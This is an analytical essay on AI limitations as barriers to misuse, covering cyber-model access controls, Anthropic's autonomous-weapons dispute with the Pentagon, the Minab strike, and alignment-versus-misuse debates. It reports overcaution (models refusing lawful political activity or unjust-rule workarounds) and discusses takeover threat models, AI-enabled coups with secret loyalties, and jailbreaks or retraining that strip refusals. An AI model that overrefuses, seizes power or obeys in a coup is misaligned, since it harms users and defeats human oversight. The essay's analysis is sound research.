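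Restricting access to partners burdens those outside the group. Fifty partners is a tiny share of the organisations that write or defend software, and small companies need to repair their code as much as large ones do. Both developers let others apply, which helps, but applicants have to know about the programme, prove who they are and wait. Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude Security is now in public beta* that legitimate work may set off its filters, and directs affected organisations to its verification programme.

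In a statement that Awesome Capital (2026) reposted, Anthropic said many users had complained that Fable 5's safeguards were "overly broad". Anthropic mentioned this as evidence that the safeguards were strong, and didn't say how many of the complaints were justified. A strict filter would draw many complaints, but so would a clumsy one that annoys programmers and misses skilled attackers. The Amazon result suggests that Fable 5's filter was at least partly clumsy.

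The June order instead excluded people by nationality. It covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that the company had to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers to comply. Even defenders whom Anthropic had already vetted lost access. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls, and advises AI companies to consider whether they need ways to check their users' nationality.

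The government presented the interruption as temporary. InfoQ quotes David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, as saying officials wanted Anthropic to fix the problem and return Fable to general release as soon as possible. Anthropic spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, then brought the models back with the extra filter described earlier.

Even when a developer restricts access to a model, people without permission may still gain access. The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos* mentions an investigation into reports that somebody had used Mythos Preview without permission through an outside supplier's systems. If the reports are right, the vetting failed for a reason unrelated to the applicants.

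At the start of December 2026, Anthropic still offered Fable 5.2 to the public and Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations. It loosened its biology blocks in August, but they still cover virology. Virologists therefore face restrictions on Claude as well as on Evo 2, but Anthropic can make an exception for a virologist it trusts.

### Comparing the three approaches

| | Leaving out knowledge | Reducing a skill | Restricting access |
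|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Evo 2 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Mythos, GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| Cost to honest users | Small for most, large for people who study human viruses | Unknown, but likely to include ordinary programmers | Small for vetted users; others get refusals or a weaker model |
| Durability | Under $100 to reverse in the models where researchers have estimated the full cost | Unknown | Lasts as long as the vetting, filters and security hold |
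| Who decides | The developer, before training | The developer, during training | The developer, for each applicant, unless a government overrules it |

The best choice depends heavily on whether people can download the model. Arc couldn't have vetted Evo 2's users without giving up the openness that made the model useful to so many researchers. Leaving out the viruses affected most of those researchers very little, and it at least kept a working tool from people who couldn't retrain the model. This seems a reasonable precaution for a downloadable model, as long as nobody mistakes it for strong protection.

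A company that runs its own model has better options. It can give a virologist access, cut off a thief or correct a filter that blocks too much. It can also switch a model off, as Anthropic did with two models in a day, whereas nobody can recall a model that has been downloaded 100,000 times. But the restricted model still has the full skill, so an intruder who gets past its security gets all of it. Leaving knowledge out of the model as well would limit that loss, and the company could still provide it to trusted users through O'Brien and colleagues' separate database.

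The case for reducing a skill is the weakest, at least for hacking. Anthropic has reported no measured benefit, and Moussouris gives a good reason to expect a drawback. The case would be stronger if someone showed that a model could lose most of its ability to attack and still repair code as well as before.

Public scrutiny matters for all three. Arc published its training data and described what it had left out, so outsiders could test the omission and show how weak a safeguard it was. Larger developers have been less open. O'Brien and colleagues found that several had mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data, but none had said precisely what they removed or how they judged the result. *The time window before biological AI spreads* raises the same concern about models trained on private or state-controlled data, because outsiders can't easily assess what those models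 can do. It proposes evaluating biological models before release, when developers can still change what they include.

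## AI judged too unreliable for autonomous weapons

In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person approving the choice. The company said Claude wasn't reliable enough. Arc had nearly the opposite concern when it left viruses out of Evo 2, because it worried that the model would become too good at designing them. Anthropic's refusal was a safeguard, since the company made it a condition of working with the military. But the reason it gave was a natural barrier, Claude's unreliability, which general progress in AI could remove.

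### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, already used Claude widely for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Anthropic made two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Amodei didn't oppose the weapons in principle and thought they "may prove critical for our national defense". But he wrote that today's best AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to run them, and that using them would endanger American soldiers as well as civilians. Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable, but the department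 had not accepted. Amodei added that the weapons would need proper oversight and guardrails, which didn't exist yet.

The department wanted to use Claude "for any lawful purpose". Fortune (2026) reports that Emil Michael, an undersecretary, called Amodei "a liar" with a "God complex" who wanted to control the military personally. The dispute raises a serious question about whether a supplier should decide what an elected government may lawfully do with a product it has bought. The department also had a practical worry. A defence official quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said the department's technology chief asked Amodei in January whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. The official said Amodei began his answer by suggesting that the Pentagon could call Anthropic, and that the answer annoyed the department. This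 is only one side's account of the meeting.

President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Hours later, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. The US military used Claude for "target identification" among other things, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026). Replacing Claude would have taken months.

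In March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views, but left the Defense Department free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority was concerned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic said it might ask the full court to review the decision.

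Both sides were therefore arguing about reliability. Anthropic feared the model would make mistakes if used in a weapon, while the department worried that Anthropic's restrictions would make the model fail when soldiers needed it.

### What happens when the model improves

Anthropic gives different reasons for its two exceptions. It opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, so a model that was better at surveillance would only strengthen that objection. Responding to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, quinn (2026), a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, found it odd that the objection to autonomous weapons was only "not wrong but early". The commenter took Amodei to mean that Anthropic would take part once AI was reliable enough.

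Amodei's demand for oversight might still apply once AI is reliable enough for autonomous weapons, but a government could meet that demand too. The statement also doesn't specify an acceptable error rate, a test or who would judge the result. The department could therefore declare the problem solved, and Anthropic would have to argue about test scores. Anthropic might not have long to prepare, given how fast METR's time horizons grew in early 2026. Programming skill is weak evidence that a model can tell combatants from civilians, but that growth shows how quickly a claim about "today's" models can go out of date. In September, Anthropic still said that AI was not yet reliable enough.

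Someone who objects to a model's failure may be asked to help fix it, and Anthropic offered to do so. If the department had accepted, the company's engineers would have been working to remove its main reason for refusing. The offer is consistent with Amodei's view that democracies may need these weapons. The same offer would work against the goal of someone who wanted the weapons never to exist and raised reliability only because generals were more likely to listen to that argument.

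Still, there are good reasons to make the argument. It may be true, it can be tested, and it appeals to people who don't share the objector's morals, since no army wants a weapon that shoots its own soldiers. It won Anthropic no leniency, because the government punished the company for both exceptions together. Anthropic's refusal also couldn't bind anyone else. In a lawsuit over Elon Musk's data centre, the government said it had used Musk's Grok model to enable strikes on Iran (Akram-Boshar, 2026, *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit*).

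### Arkin's argument for more accurate weapons

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist Ronald Arkin gave the standard argument for making autonomous weapons reliable. He thinks robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold fire until it is sure of its target. It doesn't panic or want revenge, and it can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can.

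Arkin also thinks that people under stress make the mistake of fitting new information into a story they already believe, and that robots could avoid this. Arkin's example is the *USS Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. Investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew.

Arkin compares autonomous weapons with real soldiers, so a weapon would only have to perform better than the people it replaced. If he is right, leaving the failure unrepaired means more civilians die. He has preferred a moratorium to a permanent ban, to give the technology time to reach that standard. Like Anthropic's refusal, such a moratorium ends when the technology performs well enough.

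Arkin's evidence is much stronger on how badly people behave in war than on how well machines would. A weapon would also have to be designed to spare civilians. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, says militaries rarely request such features in AI tools "so they don't get them". That may be changing. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes how Palantir, which supplies the Pentagon's main AI targeting platform, the Maven Smart System, has begun to emphasise civilian protection, though a sales pitch is weak evidence of what the software does.

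### More accurate weapons and more frequent strikes

The usual reply to Arkin is that accuracy makes force cheaper, in money and in political risk, so governments use it more. Total civilian deaths are

number of strikes × deaths per strike

If better technology cuts deaths per strike by a share r, total deaths fall only if the number of strikes grows by a factor of less than

1 / (1 − r)

For instance, a weapon that halves the deaths per strike saves no civilians if the military carries out twice as many strikes.

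Armed drones are the obvious precedent. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* says that President Obama ordered ten times as many counter-terrorism strikes as George W. Bush, partly because drones had become more available and partly because the militant threat had changed. Some of those strikes may have replaced ground raids or heavier bombing that would have killed more people, so the number of strikes alone doesn't show whether drones made things worse.

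There are more detailed figures for Somalia, where the US military introduced Project Maven, its programme for finding targets with AI, in December 2017. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm there. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the counts by Airwars, which monitors civilian harm:

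| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. Maven would have had to cut deaths per strike by 58% to keep total deaths from rising.

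Either Maven or looser rules could explain the increase in strikes. Strikes in parts of Somalia had required near certainty that no civilians would be harmed, but Trump loosened those rules shortly before Maven arrived. Lower-ranking officers could also approve strikes. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

Somalia isn't a fair test of Arkin's prediction either, because early Maven was very inaccurate. Bot Mutiny's summary cites Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which says the first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, since developers had first trained the models on drone footage from there. But the military used Maven while it was still that unreliable in new places. Manson says the military chose Somalia because "the operational risks of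 messing up weren't as high" there, which was true at least for the Pentagon.

Better detection doesn't guarantee better decisions. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed, and the commander ordered an attack on it. Shabibi reports that Barakat, a farm worker, lost an arm in the attack. Barakat said that the two friends who died were driving him home from work. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle but couldn't identify the people in it, and the three men would have been safer with a worse detector.

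### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a girls' elementary school in the southern town of Minab. O'Connor gives the death toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, reports that at least 123 children died.

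The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by 26 November, so the best account comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg, as described in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026). The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and American databases still listed the site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite pictures taken years before the attack showed that the school had a playground, its own entrances and walls separating it from the base. At least some analysts had noticed, but nobody had updated the main database used for targeting. The officials also blamed rushed schedules and heavy reliance on AI. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the site as a target.

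Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June Amodei said that Anthropic didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played. He called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" but said this use hadn't broken Anthropic's rules, because a human makes the final decision (Stan, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*, 2026). The retired general David Petraeus also believes that a person made the final decision. It isn't publicly known whether Claude had anything to do with this target, what the person who approved it saw, or how much that person relied on Maven's recommendation.

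Even with those gaps, the strike is strong evidence that unreliability doesn't prevent use. The military relied on a targeting process with serious errors, and by the end of the first month it had hit 13,000 targets. In the terms used for face recognition, the strike was a misfiring failure, and it protected nobody. Hackers who used Claude in 2025 had to check its reports because an invented password wasted their own time, but a military that bombs the wrong building may not notice the failure, because the missile hits the coordinates it was given and other people suffer the consequences.

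The pace of the strikes probably made checking worse. The US and Israel hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review each target. But the Pentagon could have spent more time on each target. In one eight-hour shift, 125 people could have independently checked 1,000 targets for an hour each, and they could have done much of that work before the war began.

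It is less clear whether a better model would have saved the school. A model that trusted the database would have repeated the database's error however well it reasoned, which casts doubt on Arkin's hope that machines won't cling to a false story. A model that compared the database with recent pictures might have detected the playground. Lewis says civilian casualties often come from unchallenged assumptions, and that AI which merely copies existing military tasks "can speed up that type of error".

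Minab isn't a direct test of Anthropic's refusal, since Maven isn't a fully autonomous weapon. Commanders may be more cautious about a system that fires by itself, because its mistakes could kill their own troops. But Anthropic's rule depended on whether a human approves the target, and a person who does so in seconds, based on a faulty file, adds little protection.

### Objections that don't depend on performance

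Some critics would object to autonomous weapons however well they worked. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, for example, argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that if such a weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime, nobody can fairly be blamed. The programmer didn't choose the target, the commander couldn't predict the choice, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Greater accuracy would make such cases rarer, but there would still be nobody to blame when one occurred.

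A government could answer Sparrow by making commanders legally responsible for whatever their weapons do, as owners are for dangerous animals. This might be unfair to some, but it would give commanders a reason to be careful. Keeping a person in charge doesn't guarantee accountability either, since the Pentagon still hadn't published its findings nine months after Minab.

The objection from dignity applies even to a perfectly accurate weapon. Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator, argued in 2013 that a machine can't understand what it means to take a life, so letting it decide whom to kill treats people as mere objects. Defenders of the weapons reply that killing someone with a shell or a landmine doesn't respect their dignity either, and that a hurried officer working through a list of targets may give each one very little thought.

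Heyns's view is hardest to defend if Arkin turns out to be right. Someone who rejects autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity alone would then have to accept that more civilians may die at human hands so that no machine makes the choice. Many people would find that unacceptable, and they would do better to rely on the worry that autonomous weapons could make it easier for governments to use force. That worry grows as the weapons improve, but it depends on evidence about how governments behave, which is still limited.

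All of these objections can support a law that stays in force after the technology improves, as some bans on face recognition do. Unlike an objection based on reliability, they also apply to a weapon that works exactly as its commanders intend, including when the commanders intend a massacre.

### The treaty talks

In November 2026, supporters of a binding treaty on autonomous weapons failed to get negotiations started at talks in Geneva. The talks were held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 98 states supported or were open to negotiating binding rules. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law covers the weapons.

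Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text got weaker during the last night. At about two in the morning, the wording was still to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. A group of experts will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only after that whether it should be binding.

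Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called this a significant step forward after more than ten years of discussion. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call for rules that preserve "meaningful human control", a standard that doesn't depend on how accurate the weapons become.

Even a binding treaty might not cover the systems in use today. The UN's definition of an autonomous weapon includes only systems that both select a target and strike it. Maven recommends targets but leaves the strike to people, so the attack on the school in Minab would probably have fallen outside such a treaty.

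## Better obedience and the people who give the orders

Governments and companies want AI systems that follow orders, and so do most people who worry about AI safety, because a powerful system that ignored its instructions could do great harm. But a system that follows instructions faithfully will also follow a tyrant's. If disobedience would have ruined the tyrant's plans, it was a natural barrier to misuse, and the researchers who corrected it made those plans easier to carry out.

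Researchers call much of this repair work alignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, use the word in a narrow technical sense: an AI is aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want, whether or not what they want is good. The definition concerns what a system tries to do, not how well it does it, so a model can be aligned or misaligned at any level of capability.

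### Why large plans need obedience

An AI that sometimes ignores orders can still do harm, but it is poorly suited to plans with many interdependent steps. Ignored orders add up over a long plan, as mistakes do over a long task, so a system that carries out nine orders in ten will probably fail at a plan with 20 essential ones. This applies to beneficial plans, such as evacuating a city, as well as harmful ones, such as seizing it. A more skilled system doesn't help the operator if it uses that skill for something else.

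In *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, the philosopher Yum (2024) argues that this difficulty also deters people. Yum discusses language agents, which use a language model to plan and which store their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary text. Supporters think this makes alignment easier, because people can state a goal in plain words and read the agent's plans. Yum accepts this but points out that it would also help terrorists and criminals. A group that wanted to build a biological weapon with AI might hesitate for fear of an error. If the group could read the system's plans, it would be less afraid and might go ahead, even if its confidence was misplaced.

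### Takeover or misuse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine the conflict for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean future AI that is better than people at almost all intellectual work.

Suppose first that such a system is misaligned, meaning it has goals its designers didn't intend. Power and resources are useful for almost any goal, so the system has a reason to acquire them, and people might get in its way. If it can overpower humanity, it may do so.

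One objection is that extreme power may not be worth the trouble if an AI has more direct ways to reach its goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a vastly superior system could gain power with little effort and pursue the direct route as well. They also expect developers to build systems with open-ended goals. More resources are always useful for a goal like maximising pleasure, unlike a limited goal like having fun tonight.

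Another objection is that AGI may be a bundle of learned habits that doesn't consistently pursue any single goal. They answer that AGI will probably plan because planning is so useful, and that training could also reward power-seeking habits. They consider the case for takeover credible but not established, and think some misaligned systems might pose much less risk than others.

If the AGI does what its operators want, they control its power and could use it to rule everyone else. The philosopher Simon Friederich made this argument in 2023. The operators needn't be wicked at the start, since power may corrupt them or pass to someone worse.

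Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung show that Friederich's conclusion, which seems to follow from the meaning of "aligned", depends on whose wishes count. An AI aligned with one group gives no weight to anybody outside it. If the group includes every being whose interests matter morally, the AI disregards none of them. That defeats the argument from the definition, though it doesn't explain how to build such a system.

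Alignment also comes in degrees. An AI might be aligned enough not to seize power but too unreliable to run a dictatorship. Another might pose both dangers, obedient enough to carry out one catastrophic attack but still likely to turn on its operators later.

It also matters whether an AI updates its goals when its operators change theirs. If it keeps the goals they first gave it, a ruler whose plans change will lose control of it. That makes long-term schemes harder, but it also leaves people with a powerful system that no longer does what anyone wants. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore describe the conflict as a tradeoff whose size depends on the alignment method and has to be determined empirically.

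### Alignment training as a tool for wrongdoers

The most common alignment methods train a model on feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, a language model supplies the feedback instead. Developers generally use these methods to make models helpful, honest and harmless, where "harmless" includes refusing dangerous requests.

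Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that training a model to be helpful and honest raises the risk of misuse, because it makes the model's answers more valuable to everyone, including people planning harm. Training the model to be harmless works against this, but attackers can get around that training with a jailbreak or remove it with a little further training. They argue that a model not trained to be helpful or honest would be much less dangerous, even if it never refused anything.

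Feedback training can also instil almost any behaviour. In the 2022 paper that introduced constitutional AI, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues warned that the method lowers the barrier to training models that behave as their creators intend, and so makes it "easier to train pernicious systems" (quoted in Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung). Constitutional AI also reduces the need for human raters, some of whom might object to rewarding a model for cruelty.

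How much a wrongdoer can do with a model depends on their access to it. Anyone who can send it messages can try a jailbreak, but retraining it requires either its files or a service that lets customers adjust it. The people who build a model therefore have the most control over it, along with anyone who steals its files or downloads them if they are public. A government could also force engineers at an AI company to retrain the company's model.

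This account of how misuse could happen is plausible, but it doesn't measure how much any method adds to the risk. Dombrowski and colleagues removed a model's refusals easily, which gives the account some support. But feedback training is already public and widely used, so one more improvement may help wrongdoers much less than the original invention did.

Safety research also aims for corrigibility, which means that a system lets people correct it or change its goals. This is meant to keep an AI from resisting correction when its developers find a mistake. But a corrigible system that can't tell who is entitled to correct it will also accept changes from a thief or a new dictator.

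Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more hopeful about research on robustness, which tries to keep a system's behaviour stable when it gets unusual or hostile input. A robust model that refuses to help with a poisoning would refuse however someone worded the request. This research doesn't give anyone a new way to choose a model's goals, so they see no direct way for it to cause a catastrophe. But they note that a system nobody can redirect is dangerous if its designers chose its goals badly.

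Their argument is stronger for misuse by users than for misuse by designers. A dictator would also want a robust AI, because rebels couldn't persuade it to disobey.

### Soldiers and officials who could refuse

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that obedient AI could remove an old check on power. People who want to seize a country have needed soldiers to take it and officials to run it, and the soldiers and officials could refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to depose Mikhail Gorbachev, but members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group would need far fewer people to cooperate. Davidson and colleagues also worry about secret loyalties, where an AI behaves normally until the person it really serves needs it.

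A simple model shows why the number of people matters. Suppose a plot needs k people, each of them refuses with probability r, and one refusal is enough to stop it. The chance that nobody refuses is

(1 − r)ᵏ

If each person has a 5% chance of refusing, a plot that needs 100 people has a 0.6% chance of getting everyone to comply. If AI cuts the number to five, the chance rises to 77%.

Real plots can survive some refusals. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, a Chinese general, refused to lead troops against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities imprisoned him, and other units carried out the massacre. People also influence one another, so their refusals aren't independent, and a first refusal can encourage others to refuse or frighten them into obeying. Human refusal is therefore an unreliable check, but a ruler who depends on thousands of people still has to consider what they will tolerate.

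Replacing those people with AI that sometimes refuses wouldn't restore the same check, because a thousand copies of one model will tend to make the same decision when they get the same order. If the model reliably refuses to help with coups, all the copies will refuse, which is a stronger check than soldiers' consciences provide. But if someone finds a way past the refusal, the whole force may comply at once.

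### Disobedience by accident

An AI that disobeys by accident is a poor substitute for a soldier who disobeys on principle. The soldier refuses an order to fire on a crowd but still obeys an order to deliver food to it. An AI that ignores one order in ten at random does so regardless of what the order is, even if it is an order to stop firing.

Accidental disobedience can still protect people from schemes that need long, close coordination. It protects them less from a single act of destruction, which only has to succeed once. It also deters only people who care about the errors. Those willing to risk strangers' lives are the least likely to wait for a reliable system, and armed forces have already used AI in targeting despite serious mistakes. A disobedient system may also spoil a plot by killing people the plotters meant to spare.

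Yum argues that accidents are the smaller danger because their results are often harmless, as when translation software garbles a name or an AI meant to write Christmas carols produces nonsense, whereas an AI built to destroy is almost always dangerous. Kirk-Giannini replies in *Is Alignment Unsafe?* that these examples involve simple systems, while people who fear misalignment are worried about advanced agents that competently do something nobody intended. Kirk-Giannini is surely right that the harmless examples prove little, because the damage from a mistake depends on what the system controls. A garbled name does little harm in a menu, but in a list of people to arrest it could lead police to detain the wrong person.

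A coup that relied on disobedient AI could also end worse than either side expected. The plotters would have to give AI systems power over the army and the government, and would have few people left to keep those systems in check. If the systems then stopped obeying, the plotters could themselves become victims of the AI takeover that alignment researchers fear.

### Refusing on principle

A system can be loyal and still refuse some orders, as a good employee does. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) recommends training AI agents to be loyal to the person they act for, except where this would break the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) discusses a similar proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues, who think advanced agents should refuse illegal actions even when these would benefit the people they serve. They base this on the law governing human agents, which assumes that people must still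 obey the law when acting for someone else.

Such refusals would replace the natural barrier of unreliability. Their large advantage is that honest users could rely on the system and know roughly where its limits were. They also depend on alignment, because developers who can't get a model to do what they want can't get it to refuse consistently either.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that an AGI with a firm goal of resisting misuse would mostly succeed, since it would be more capable than the people trying to misuse it. But they doubt that developers will build one, because few customers want an assistant that resists them. They also worry that developers will build a system obedient enough to carry out large plans but not firm enough to refuse terrible ones.

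The law is an imperfect limit, because a ruler who controls the legislature and the courts can make oppression legal. A law-following AI would still obstruct a general with no authority to give the order. It could also force a president to change the law first, which takes time and usually happens in public. This works only if the AI can check the law itself instead of taking the president's word for it.

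### Who decides what an AI refuses

At present, developers mostly decide which orders a model follows. An essay in Lawfare argues that treating Claude as "a good person" hides the fact that power lies with the company that builds, configures and sells it. *AI Agents and the Law* describes how a developer's own idea of harmlessness, or secret instructions from a company that deploys an agent, can conflict with loyalty to the user. A company could use either to serve its own interests and call the result safety. The same conflict arose in military work, where Anthropic's restrictions clashed with the Pentagon's demand to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

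Several studies from 2026 examine what models refuse in practice. Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, tested 24 models, half of them American and half Chinese, on requests for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's. The requests didn't mention any particular means, so a model that refused had to be reacting to the aim or the people involved. Averaged over all the models, these were the results:

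| What the user wanted | Share refused |
|---|---|
| To gain power without taking it from anyone | 3.1% |
| To reduce another party's power without gaining any | 14.5% |
| To take power from another party | 23.6% |
| To take power from an individual | 13.8% |
| To take power from a whole society | 41.3% |

Every model refused requests to help take power from others more often than it refused milder requests. There was also weak evidence that models were more cautious with users who already had a lot of power. So the models distinguish between these requests, which they would not do if they were disobeying by accident.

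But the models still helped with more than half the requests to take power from a society. That isn't always wrong, since some of the requests were set in fiction and a change of power can be legitimate. A bigger problem is that the models' average refusal rates ranged from about 1% to 35%, so somebody planning a coup could choose one that hardly ever refuses. Martorell and colleagues sent each request only once and turned off the models' reasoning, and models that reason before answering may behave differently.

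Refusals can also protect a government from its citizens. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, changing only the place, which might be Beijing, Washington or an invented town. Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse when the activity was in China. They also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the aim was to support the government. Earlier research found a similar pattern in Chinese censorship, which targeted collective action more than criticism.

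Liu and colleagues can't show that Chinese regulation caused the pattern, because the models also differ in their training data and design. In their broader comparison, the gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for harmful political requests than for other harmful ones, but this could have been due to chance, and it disappeared when they left out the two most permissive American models. The comparison between Beijing and Washington is more convincing because it tests the same model on nearly identical wording.

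Martorell and colleagues found that models were more willing to help others take power from the United States than to help Americans take it from others. This was as true of American models as of Chinese ones, so a developer's country doesn't explain every political bias. Probably nobody planned this one, which suggests that even a developer who writes careful rules about power may end up with a model that applies them unevenly.

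A model can also defer too much to rules. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested 18 model configurations on requests to get round rules that were unjust, absurd, imposed by an illegitimate authority or open to justified exceptions. The models refused 75.4% of the time. In most cases they discussed why the rule might not deserve obedience, but they often still didn't help. An AI that always upholds the existing rules protects whoever made them. After a coup, for example, a model like this might refuse to help citizens get round the new regime's curfew.

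All these studies tested the kinds of requests that users send. A developer who wants a model to obey a harmful order can instead retrain it, and a government may be able to compel the developer to do so. The studies therefore can't show whether a model's principles would survive an order from the people who control it. Better obedience also doesn't automatically bring better refusals, as Anthropic's mixed results for Claude Mythos 5.1 showed.

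### Replies in favour of alignment work

Kirk-Giannini, who helped to develop the proposal that Yum criticises, agrees that alignment could make misuse easier, but argues that Yum relies on the wrong comparison to conclude that the harm from easier alignment probably outweighs the good. Yum weighs good results of aligned AI, such as better cancer detection, against bad ones, such as surveillance and cyberattacks. Many of these would happen without any progress on alignment, because they depend on advances in computer vision and language models. The comparison should count only the difference that alignment makes, including the catastrophe it is meant to prevent, which Yum leaves out.

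Suppose, for example, that without better alignment there is a 10% chance of an AI takeover and a 3% chance of catastrophic misuse, that the two can't both happen, and that they would be equally bad. If alignment work cuts the chance of takeover to 4% and doubles the chance of misuse to 6%, the total risk falls from 13% to 10%. If it cuts the chance of takeover only to 8% and still doubles the chance of misuse, the total rises to 14%. Nobody knows the real numbers, so Kirk-Giannini's argument shows that Yum hasn't proved the pessimistic conclusion, but it doesn't prove the opposite.

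The comparison also depends on the period it covers. Friederich points out that the risk from misalignment would mostly pass once developers were building aligned systems, while the risk that someone abuses an aligned system would last as long as such systems exist. A 1% chance of catastrophic abuse each year would amount to about a 40% chance over 50 years. A repair that reduces the total risk over ten years might therefore increase it over a century.

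Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give a reason to be less pessimistic about those later years. Misuse depends on who has access to AI, what they want and who is watching them, all of which laws and institutions can influence. Institutions may be unable to stop a sufficiently powerful system once it has set out to disempower humanity. This difference favours alignment work, provided the institutions survive long enough to control the people who benefit from it.

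Better governance might also reduce both risks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest slowing the race between developers, requiring independent risk assessments before release, and making companies liable for harm. Unlike most alignment methods, these measures don't give anyone finer control over what an AI does.

A practical reply is also that customers pay for systems that follow instructions, so companies will keep improving obedience whatever safety researchers do, much as Byrnes expected them to fix careless work. If safety researchers stayed away, they would delay this only slightly. They have more influence over whether a more obedient system also refuses the right things, since customers have less reason to pay for that.

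Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't ask anyone to abandon alignment, but they want more research on ways to prevent a takeover that don't involve fine control over an AI's behaviour. They also want safety tests to cover what designers and thieves, as well as users, could do with a model. They want technical papers on alignment to include a short assessment of how wrongdoers might use the method. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that danger in 2022 but still published constitutional AI.

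## When leaving a failure alone is justified

Developers usually have to decide how long to delay repairing a failure, and whether the delay would protect anybody. The eight cases differ in five ways that affect this decision: whether the failure blocked misuse or only made it go wrong, whom the failure hurt, whether others could supply the repaired ability, how long the barrier lasted, and whether a safeguard could replace it.

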